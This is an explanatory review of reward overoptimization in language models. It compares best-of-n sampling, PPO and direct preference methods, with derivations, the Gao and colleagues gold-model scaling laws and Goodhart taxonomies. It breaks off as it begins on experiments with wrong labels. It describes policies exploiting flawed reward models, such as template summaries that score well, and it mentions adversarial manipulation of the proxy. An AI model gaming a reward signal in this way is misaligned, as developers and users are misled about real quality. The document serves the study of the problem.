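# How reward overoptimization differs across best-of-n sampling, policy-gradient reinforcement learning and direct preference methods

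## The three methods and how overoptimization is measured

Reward overoptimization occurs when a language model's score on a learned measure of quality keeps rising, during training or use, while the quality itself falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The learned measure is usually a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human judgements to give each response a numerical score. Developers then steer a language model towards high-scoring responses. People like the responses better at first, but begin to like them less if the optimization goes too far.

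Overoptimization can occur with three methods. Best-of-n sampling draws several responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score higher, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference methods train the language model on human choices without a separate reward model.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used human judges to measure how summary quality rose and then fell. They trained models with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, varied the strength of the optimisation, and asked labellers to compare the output with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated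 with human preference. One overoptimized model wrote almost every summary to the same template, which included the misspelt phrase "stubbornly postponees" and ended with "pls halp", though the summaries still gave the rough gist of the post. Everyday cases look milder, such as the training runs described in the RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, where the reward climbs steadily while other evaluations peak and decline, and the answers grow wordy and confident without becoming more helpful.

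### Preference data and the proxy reward

The starting data is a set of comparisons, each made up of a prompt x and two responses. A labeller preferred one response (y_w, for "winner") to the other (y_l, for "loser"). Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons of summaries.

To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

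p(y₁ beats y₂, given x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO below depends on this.

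A reward model typically starts as a copy of a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Training lowers the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the comparisons, which raises the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the labellers' choices. The trained model's output is the proxy reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives two prevailing explanations for why the proxy can diverge from what people want. One is that optimisation produces responses unlike any in the training comparisons, and the reward model may score these highly even when they are poor. The other is that the reward model has learned spurious correlations even within familiar text. Length is the standard example, and Stiennon and colleagues measured it by having people make small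 edits that improved a summary. When the edit also shortened the summary, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Selection creates a further problem because the response with the highest proxy reward out of many tends to be one that the proxy overrates, even if the proxy's errors are unbiased on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

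### The procedures

Best-of-n is the simplest method. It draws n responses to the prompt from the reference policy, which is the language model before optimisation, scores each with the proxy, and returns the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change. The extra computation happens at the time of use, since every answer takes n generations, and raising n strengthens the optimisation. Only the ranking of the n responses matters, so changing the reward scale has no effect if the order stays the same. Best-of-n can compete with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the 64 attempts visited many more websites.

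PPO does change the weights. A policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training starts from the reference policy and runs in a loop:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. PPO adjusts the weights so that responses which scored better than expected become more probable, and a built-in limit keeps each adjustment small.
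4. The next batch comes from the adjusted policy.

Because the policy moves, the reward model must keep scoring text of a kind that nobody labelled. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty, so that the quantity PPO maximised was

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π is the current policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The log term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The penalty makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. A developer can strengthen the optimisation by lowering β or training for longer.

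*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. For each pair, the training code computes the probability of both responses under the current policy and under the reference policy. It then adjusts the weights so that the preferred response gains probability, relative to the reference, faster than the rejected one does. Training doesn't sample responses from the policy or score them with a reward model. The procedure resembles supervised classification, and showing its connection to reward takes a short derivation.

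### From the KL penalty to DPO

Take the penalised objective of PPO. For a given prompt, find the policy π that maximises

(average of r(x, y) over responses y from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy has an exact form:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the optimum.

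This reweighting is called exponential tilting. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B a probability of 0.1, and the rewards are 0 for A and 2 for B. The tilted policy gives B a probability of 0.45 when β = 1 and 0.86 when β = 0.5. The calculation is the same whether B's reward is accurate or the proxy has overrated B. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

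Nobody can sample directly from a real language model's tilted policy because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, choosing even the next token would require a sum over every possible continuation. Training with PPO and a KL penalty is one way to approximate it. In an experiment, researchers can also compute it on a finite pool of responses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, drew 8,192 responses to each test prompt and tilted the weights within that pool, which gave them an idealised form of reinforcement learning to compare with best-of-n on the same responses.

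DPO runs the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward constant Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, so the constant cancels. Put the remaining difference into the training loss of the reward model, write π for the policy in training, and the result is the DPO loss: the average of −log σ(z) over the preference pairs, where

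z = β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

The quantity β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward. Every policy defines one, even if that reward is a poor measure of quality. The derivation makes DPO equivalent to penalised reinforcement learning at the exact optimum. Training on a finite set of pairs may not reach that optimum, because the pairs leave much of the policy's behaviour undetermined.

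Rafailov and colleagues place DPO in a wider family by replacing −log σ with a general function g, so that training minimises the average of g(z). They study these choices:

- DPO: g(z) = −log σ(z)
- IPO, identity preference optimisation: g(z) = (z − 1)²
- SLiC, sequence likelihood calibration: g(z) = max(0, 1 − z)

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so z is 0 for every pair. The DPO loss keeps falling however large z becomes, but more and more slowly. The SLiC loss reaches zero at z = 1 and stays there, so increasing z further doesn't reduce it. The IPO loss is also lowest at z = 1 but rises beyond it, which pushes z back toward 1 when it overshoots. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that, as a side effect, IPO targets the same margin for every pair, whether the better response was slightly better or far better.

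IPO also has a different objective, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes as maximising the probability that a response from the policy beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus a KL penalty. This objective needs no Bradley–Terry reward. The squared loss then keeps the policy's probability ratios close to those of the reference, which minimising the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not do.

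The constant in the IPO loss varies between papers. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) writes the loss as (z − 1/2)², and *Margin Adaptive DPO* also sets the target at 1/2. A version with a target of 1 has the same minimum if its β is twice as large, so a β of 0.1 can require twice the shift in probabilities in one paper as in another. A fair comparison of IPO with other methods therefore requires measuring how far the policy moved.

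### Replacing the labellers with a gold model

Tracing a curve that rises and then falls takes many measurements, and each needs many human judgements because neighbouring points differ only slightly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They called its score the gold reward and treated it as the ground truth within the experiment.

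Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scales so that the policy before optimisation scored 0 on average. In nearly all the PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero, so the strength of optimisation depended on how long the run lasted.

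Scoring another response with a gold model takes very little compute, and one pool of responses per prompt is enough to plot gold reward against n for best-of-n. The N responses in a pool are ranked by proxy reward from 1 (worst) to N (best). Best-of-n selects the response at rank i from a random subset of size n if the subset includes it and the other n − 1 responses all rank below it. The probability of this is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing the gold rewards weighted by these probabilities gives the expected gold reward for every n up to N, with much less noise than repeated random draws.

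Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this design measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people intend, as when labellers choose an answer that merely looks right. They also warn that reward models may correlate with one another. Their gold and proxy models were both derived from GPT-3, and an error shared by both would not appear as a fall in gold reward. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using different model families, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters built on Qwen3.

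Research on direct preference methods has relied on win rate as a looser substitute for gold reward. Rafailov and colleagues trained on the Reddit summary data, had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset, and measured the share of comparisons that the model won. Gao and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and grade the results, whereas here people supplied the preferences and GPT-4 did the grading. A fall in win rate can therefore partly reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and those people. Win rate is also limited to the range from 0 to 1, so the size of a fall in win rate is not comparable with the size of a fall in gold reward.

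### KL divergence and the distance d

The vertical axis of these experiments shows quality. The horizontal axis usually shows how far the policy has moved from the reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y from π, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Experimenters also average the KL divergence over prompts, and its unit is the nat when they use natural logarithms. OpenAI illustrates the scale with a filter that accepts only a subset of responses. If the policy returns the first response that passes, the KL divergence is minus the log of the probability that a random response passes. One nat corresponds to a filter that accepts about 37% of responses, and ten nats to one that accepts about 1 in 22,000.

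Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the square root of the divergence, d = √KL, and fitted curves for the gold reward as a function of d. For small changes in the policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance.

For best-of-n a formula gives the divergence. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward and record each one's position as a number u between 0 and 1. A response from the reference policy has a u spread evenly over that range. The best of n has density n·u^(n−1), which crowds towards 1. Averaging the log of that density over the winners gives

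KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) | d | Filter with the same KL accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | every response |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 in 1.9 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 in 24 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1 in 368 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1 in 22,000 |

Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about four nats, which is why best-of-n suits small amounts of optimisation.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. For any n, best-of-n can at most return 1 every time, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. The formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. It overestimates the distance because the same response appears repeatedly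 among the n draws.

The formula is accurate when repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. A response of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the error is negligible for long open-ended answers, even at n = 60,000. The formula is useless for yes-or-no questions. It can only overestimate the divergence, so a correction would move the best-of-n curve to the left, showing more quality gained or lost per nat.

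No such formula exists for a policy that PPO or DPO has trained. Researchers have to sample responses from the trained policy, compute their log-probabilities under both that policy and the reference, and average the difference. Rafailov and colleagues show that averaging this difference over the preferred responses in a DPO dataset instead gives roughly the negative of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the trained policy.

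### What "equal optimisation" could mean

Gao and colleagues argue against using KL divergence as a common scale for comparing methods, even though it can be measured for any policy relative to the reference. A policy can drift in directions unrelated to reward, which adds nats of KL without changing the proxy or gold score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. OpenAI gives the same warning in the words "not all nats are equal".

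The methods can also be compared by proxy reward, which both best-of-n and PPO try to raise. In an early comparison at the same average proxy reward, Stiennon and colleagues found that human labellers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy was farther from the reference in KL. They published no figures for this comparison, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, the choice of measure matters, because PPO would look less efficient than best-of-n when compared by KL but similar when compared by proxy reward.

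Direct preference methods fit this second scale badly because they have no separate proxy. Their implicit reward cannot replace one, because its average over the policy's own responses equals β times the KL divergence, so it only measures distance again. An experimenter could score DPO's output with an independent reward model, but DPO never optimised that model's score. All the methods can, however, start from the same preference data. Testing whether best-of-n, PPO and the direct methods lose quality in the same way at equal optimisation therefore requires deciding if "equal" means the same KL divergence, the same proxy reward or the same preference data.

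## Gold-model experiments comparing best-of-n with PPO

In the founding experiment comparing overoptimization under best-of-n and PPO, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. The curves had different shapes, and PPO moved the policy much farther from the reference before the gains and losses appeared.

### The runs

The prompts came from InstructGPT and covered a broad range of written instructions. The reference policy, already trained on human-written demonstrations, had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a few. Gao and colleagues also trained two proxy reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but dropped them because their accuracy was close to chance.

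"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used mostly default settings for PPO. Its best-of-n experiments first went up to n = 1,000 and later to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the initial policy. According to OpenAI, earlier reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about the same KL before true quality began to decline.

One prompt in the data was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are the answers that best-of-n returned as n increased, with the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of 12 million parameters:

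| n | Answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

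At n = 10, best-of-n selects the right answer, the sponge. At n = 30, the pool contains an answer that the proxy scores higher, so best-of-n no longer selects the sponge at that or any larger n. The gold reward for this question falls and then rises again, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The gold reward is the ground truth only because the experiment defines it that way, and here the gold model scores the pothole slightly above the sponge.

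### The fitted curves

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold reward under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

and under PPO it followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β are separate for each method and can change with the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. In both formulas, α sets how much the policy gains early on, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The gain per unit of distance falls linearly with d under best-of-n but with the logarithm of d under PPO, where the decline slows as d grows.

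Summaries of the work often describe both methods with a single curve. Aouad and colleagues, for example, describe gold reward as rising like the square root of KL and then declining. That matches best-of-n, where gold reward near the reference policy is roughly α·d, with d the square root of KL. The PPO formula has no region where gold reward is approximately linear in d.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a reason to expect reward to grow linearly at first with d, the square root of KL. The reference policy was not optimised for reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be exactly at a peak, and a small change in the policy should change the reward proportionally. KL grows with the square of that change, so d also grows in proportion to it. The paper reports a roughly linear relationship during PPO training,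 but it measured reward with a learned preference model, so the result describes proxy reward rather than true quality.

The two formulas are more closely related than they look. Gao and colleagues also tried fitting PPO with the power law

R(d) = d · (α − β·d^γ)

where γ is an extra parameter. Setting γ = 1 gives the best-of-n curve. For PPO the best fits had small values of γ, and when γ is small, d^γ is approximately 1 + γ·log d. The power law then has nearly the same shape as the logarithmic formula, which needs one parameter fewer, so they kept the logarithm. Another candidate replaced log d with log(1 + d). It behaves better near the reference policy, but it extrapolated substantially worse.

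The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than the evidence for the PPO formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula before they had data beyond n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they ran the experiment with 60,000 samples. That extended the horizontal axis only from d = 2.4 to d = 3.2, so the test was less demanding than the sample counts suggest. The published version of the paper states that they chose the PPO formula after seeing the whole dataset. They then fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and checked the extrapolation to the rest. That check can reveal unstable coefficients, but it can't rule out that the formula fits these particular runs by chance.

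### Where the gold reward peaks

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2β·d. It reaches zero at

d = α / (2β), where R = α² / (4β)

Beyond the peak, the gold reward falls, and the whole gain is gone at d = α/β. This is twice the peak distance and, because KL is the square of d, four times the peak KL. The caption of the paper's plot of predicted maximum gold scores gives the maximum as α/(2β), but that is the position of the peak, not its height.

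For PPO the slope is α − β − β·log d, which reaches zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β·d

The height follows because log d equals α/β − 1 at the peak, so the bracketed term in the formula equals β. The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β. The distance there is e times the peak distance, and the KL is e², or about 7.4, times the peak KL.

Dividing each curve's distance and gold reward by their values at the peak removes the coefficients, so only the shapes are compared. If s is the rescaled distance, the gold reward as a fraction of its maximum is s(2 − s) for best-of-n and s(1 − log s) for PPO.

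| KL as a multiple of the peak KL | Best-of-n: share of the maximum gain | PPO: share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

If the formulas hold, overshooting the best KL by a factor of two loses about 8% of the possible gain with PPO and 17% with best-of-n. Misjudging when to stop therefore loses less with PPO, as long as the error is measured as a multiple of each method's best KL.

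### Reward model size, data and policy size

Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, and varied the size of the proxy reward model. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, α hardly changed with proxy size, so they used a single value for all the proxies and let only β vary. In both methods β decreased as the proxy got larger, so a larger proxy could be optimised further before the gold reward began to fall.

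The same fall in β has very different effects in the two formulas. With illustrative rather than fitted values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward under PPO peaks at 1.36, at a KL of 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to about 20 nats and raises it to 1.79. Under best-of-n, the same 20% cut in β, with α unchanged, increases the KL at the peak by 56% and the peak gold reward by 25%. The best stopping point for PPO is therefore highly sensitive to the quality of the reward model, and a KL budget that suits one proxy could be far too large or too small for another.

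To study the effect of data size, Gao and colleagues fixed the proxy reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons it was trained on. For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of proxy size and data size. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. The coefficients didn't follow as clean a trend as they did for model size, although Aouad and colleagues later fitted a law to the peak gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and larger models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to pass this threshold. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, so it may be peculiar to this setup.

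Training the reward model repeatedly on the same comparisons made little difference. A reward model that guesses at random has a validation loss of 0.693. Averaged over model sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 brought it to 0.655. Only the new comparisons improved the gold reward after optimisation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, however they reached that loss, but found only weak evidence for this.

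The quality of the proxy also mattered in an earlier test with human judges. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples to optimise summaries for their reward models and for ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. Summaries chosen using ROUGE were worse, and their quality declined much sooner as n grew.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, first against a 12-million-parameter proxy and then against a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. A larger policy might exploit a weak reward model faster, which would make its gold reward peak at a smaller KL, but the two policies peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, and the larger policy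 moved a smaller distance in KL for the same number of PPO steps. The result is preliminary because it covers only two policy sizes, and the models are small by current standards.

### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their main PPO runs because of results from a separate set of runs. Those runs varied the strength of the penalty and used a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each.

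The curves of gold reward against KL overlapped for the different penalties. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but at any given KL the gold reward was the same as in a run without a penalty. A developer could therefore have reached every point on the curve by running PPO without a penalty and stopping at the right moment. The proxy reward, however, was higher for a penalised policy at the same KL, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. A developer who saw only the proxy would have concluded that the penalty made training more efficient.

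They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that the experimenter chooses before training. Leo Gao, posting as leogao in an online discussion of the paper, was less confident in it than in the paper's other results because runs with other settings had not always behaved this way, although the pattern had appeared again in other environments. Gao guessed that the gap was wider because penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and something odd happens during the extra steps. Nobody had checked whether a penalised policy and an early-stopped one resemble each other. They could differ despite earning equal gold reward at equal KL, and the difference in proxy reward suggests that they do.

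Unlike Gao and colleagues, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though it requires more training steps. The disagreement is about whether a penalty changes the gold reward reached at a given KL or only how far KL increases. The overlapping curves favour the second answer, but only for one reward model, one policy size and one set of PPO settings.

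PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, which slows the growth of the KL divergence from the reference even without a KL penalty. This indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues say they don't know why.

### Comparing the methods by KL and by proxy reward

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold reward, and far more before the gold reward began to fall. In *Lecture 9* of a course on learning from human feedback, Lambert puts the difference at roughly a factor of ten, with a sharper downturn for the small reward models under PPO. Over the first few nats, best-of-n improved quickly while PPO had barely started. At 10 nats, best-of-n could be past its peak while PPO was still improving, which could make PPO look like the safer method.

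Best-of-n and PPO raised the proxy reward by different amounts at the same KL, so KL is not a reliable way to compare how much the two methods optimised. The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Error in the KL formula for best-of-n cannot explain the gap between best-of-n and PPO. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula can only overstate the divergence, so correcting it would widen the gap.

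Within a single method, KL gives smooth curves for each reward model size, and policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues therefore use KL to track a single method but reject it for comparing methods.

When gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, best-of-n and PPO follow much more similar paths, with gold reward rising at first and later falling behind proxy reward. Most of PPO's apparent slowness disappears, which agrees with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that the two methods performed roughly equally when people judged the summaries.

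PPO and best-of-n still differ in two ways. Early in training, PPO has a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it must raise the proxy reward further than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Later, PPO overtakes best-of-n, and its gold reward peaks at a higher value.

When optimized against the same proxies, PPO reached a higher peak gold-model score than best-of-n. This difference deserves the most weight because it does not depend on the choice of horizontal axis. Plotting the curves against proxy reward, training steps or computing time instead of KL would move the peaks sideways without changing their height. The size of PPO's advantage could depend on its settings, since a badly tuned run might peak lower.

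| Comparison | What Gao and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Gold reward at equal KL | PPO improves later and declines later |
| Gold reward at equal proxy reward | Similar curves, with PPO behind at first |
| Highest gold reward reached | Higher with PPO |

### Selection on noise and the coefficient α

Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients with a taxonomy of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Its simplest category, regressional Goodhart, covers a proxy that equals true quality plus random error. Call the gold reward X and the error Z, and suppose that they are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. A response with proxy reward c then has an expected gold reward of

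E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is linear, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Because Z is independent of X, the covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X), and the variance of X + Z is Var(X) + Var(Z).

Suppose the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope is then 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. A response with a proxy reward of 3 has an expected gold reward of 2.4, and one with a proxy reward of 5 has an expected gold reward of 4. Stronger selection therefore increases the shortfall, here from 0.6 to 1, but the gold reward keeps rising. The slope is a ratio of positive numbers, so it stays positive however large the error is. Under these assumptions, a method that chooses responses only by their proxy reward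 raises the average gold reward whenever it raises the average proxy reward.

Random error of this kind can therefore explain why the gold reward lags behind the proxy, but not why it falls. The gold reward does fall in the experiments, so either the error has a different distribution or there is another cause. The identity also holds approximately for small errors with strict upper and lower limits, but it doesn't cover errors that are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that with such heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base model.

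The identity suggests a meaning for α. In the experiments, the proxy reward grew roughly linearly with d. If random error were the only problem, the gold reward would also grow linearly, but with a smaller slope. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of selection on noise.

This reading is more convincing for best-of-n than for PPO. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope of the gold reward. In the PPO formula, it is the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats would move that point and change the ratio of α to β, even if the policy stayed the same. Because PPO's α depends on the unit in this way, it can't cleanly separate one cause of error from another.

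For best-of-n, the proxy reward curved slightly, and a straight line fit it poorly. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward under either method, even though both methods optimise it directly. The measured slope also depends on the proxy's scale, which they set after the experiments by adjusting each proxy's confidence to match the gold model's on held-out comparisons.

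### Failure outside the training distribution and the coefficient β

Gao and colleagues expect the fall in gold reward to come mainly from extremal Goodhart, in which the relationship between proxy and quality breaks down in unusual cases, and they attribute most of β to it. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any the reward model trained on, and these keep gaining proxy reward after the extra length has stopped helping. If this explanation is right, β shrinks in larger reward models because they are more robust to unfamiliar text.

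The explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. Gao and colleagues did not measure how unusual the optimised responses were or separate familiar responses from unfamiliar ones. The fitted curve shows that the gold reward starts to fall and that this effect is weaker with larger proxies, but other explanations could also predict both findings. The version published in 2023 keeps the interpretation of α but omits the section on extremal Goodhart.

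A reader of the online discussion objected that Goodhart effects need not separate neatly into terms of a formula. Leo Gao replied that the part of the problem that satisfies the identity's assumptions does separate, and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". Causal Goodhart, another category in the taxonomy, is an example of the difficulty. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, in which case making an answer longer does not improve it. In these experiments, the mistake of lengthening answers to improve them would look the same as selection on noise.

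The last category, adversarial Goodhart, occurs when a policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted laws might break down for models that can. The curves are therefore a poor guide to how a much more capable policy would behave when optimized against a reward model.

The formula for PPO also gives a prediction about collecting fresh preferences during training. Suppose a developer splits a run of total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances simply add up, each round contributes the gain for a distance of d/k, and the total is

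R(d) = k · (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)) = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)

The extra gain from k rounds is β·d·log k. Fresh data offsets the damage that β describes but does not change α, so new reward models would help with unfamiliar responses but not with random error. The assumptions must fail at some point, because adding β·log k to α multiplies both the peak distance and the peak gold reward by k, which would let a developer improve the policy without limit just by collecting data more often. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, and they did not run the experiment.

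### Limits of the experiment

The PPO formula fails close to the reference policy. Its slope is α − β − β·log d, which grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the formula implies an infinite rate of improvement at the start of training. The small-change argument in the Anthropic paper predicts a finite rate. Holding α constant across proxies also makes all the fitted curves pass through the same gold reward at 1 nat. Below that point, the formula oddly predicts higher gold reward for the proxies with a larger β, which are the smaller and worse ones. The formula is better used to describe the middle and later parts of a run.

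The experiments compare best-of-n with a single configuration of PPO. Most of its settings were defaults, and different settings might produce different trends. The ten-fold difference in KL and the height of the PPO peak could change with the learning rate or the size of each update. This is less of a problem for best-of-n, which has almost nothing to tune apart from n.

All the reported curves come from a single environment, the InstructGPT prompts. Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results on WebGPT, a web-browsing task, but give no fits for it. Later works, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), studied both best-of-n and PPO again.

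The Anthropic paper offers some independent support, using real human preferences. It split the human comparisons into halves, trained a preference model on each half, and ran PPO against only one of the models. The two models gave similar scores early in training. Later, the model that PPO was optimising gave higher scores than the other, and this gap appeared sooner with smaller preference models. The gap shows that the policy exploited features of one particular reward model, but it does not establish the shape of the true-quality curve, because both models learned from the same kind of data and may make the same mistakes.

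Shared mistakes are also a problem for the gold-model design. In the published version, Gao and colleagues say their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. Their largest proxy had the same architecture as the gold model and half as many parameters. Some of the improvement with larger proxies may therefore come from sharing more of the gold model's errors, which would make β look smaller than if people judged the responses.

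## Later gold-model experiments: label noise, ensembles and more preference data

Gao and colleagues trained each proxy on labels that always agreed with the gold model, then optimized against that proxy alone. Later researchers added wrong labels, combined several reward models, collected more comparisons and retrained the reward model partway through optimization. Overoptimization was still harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n, although PPO had usually moved much farther from the reference policy.

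### Wrong labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies ranged from 7 million to 1.3 billion. The gold model compared pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Human annotators typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons, so in one condition the experimenters flipped the labels on 25% of the pairs.

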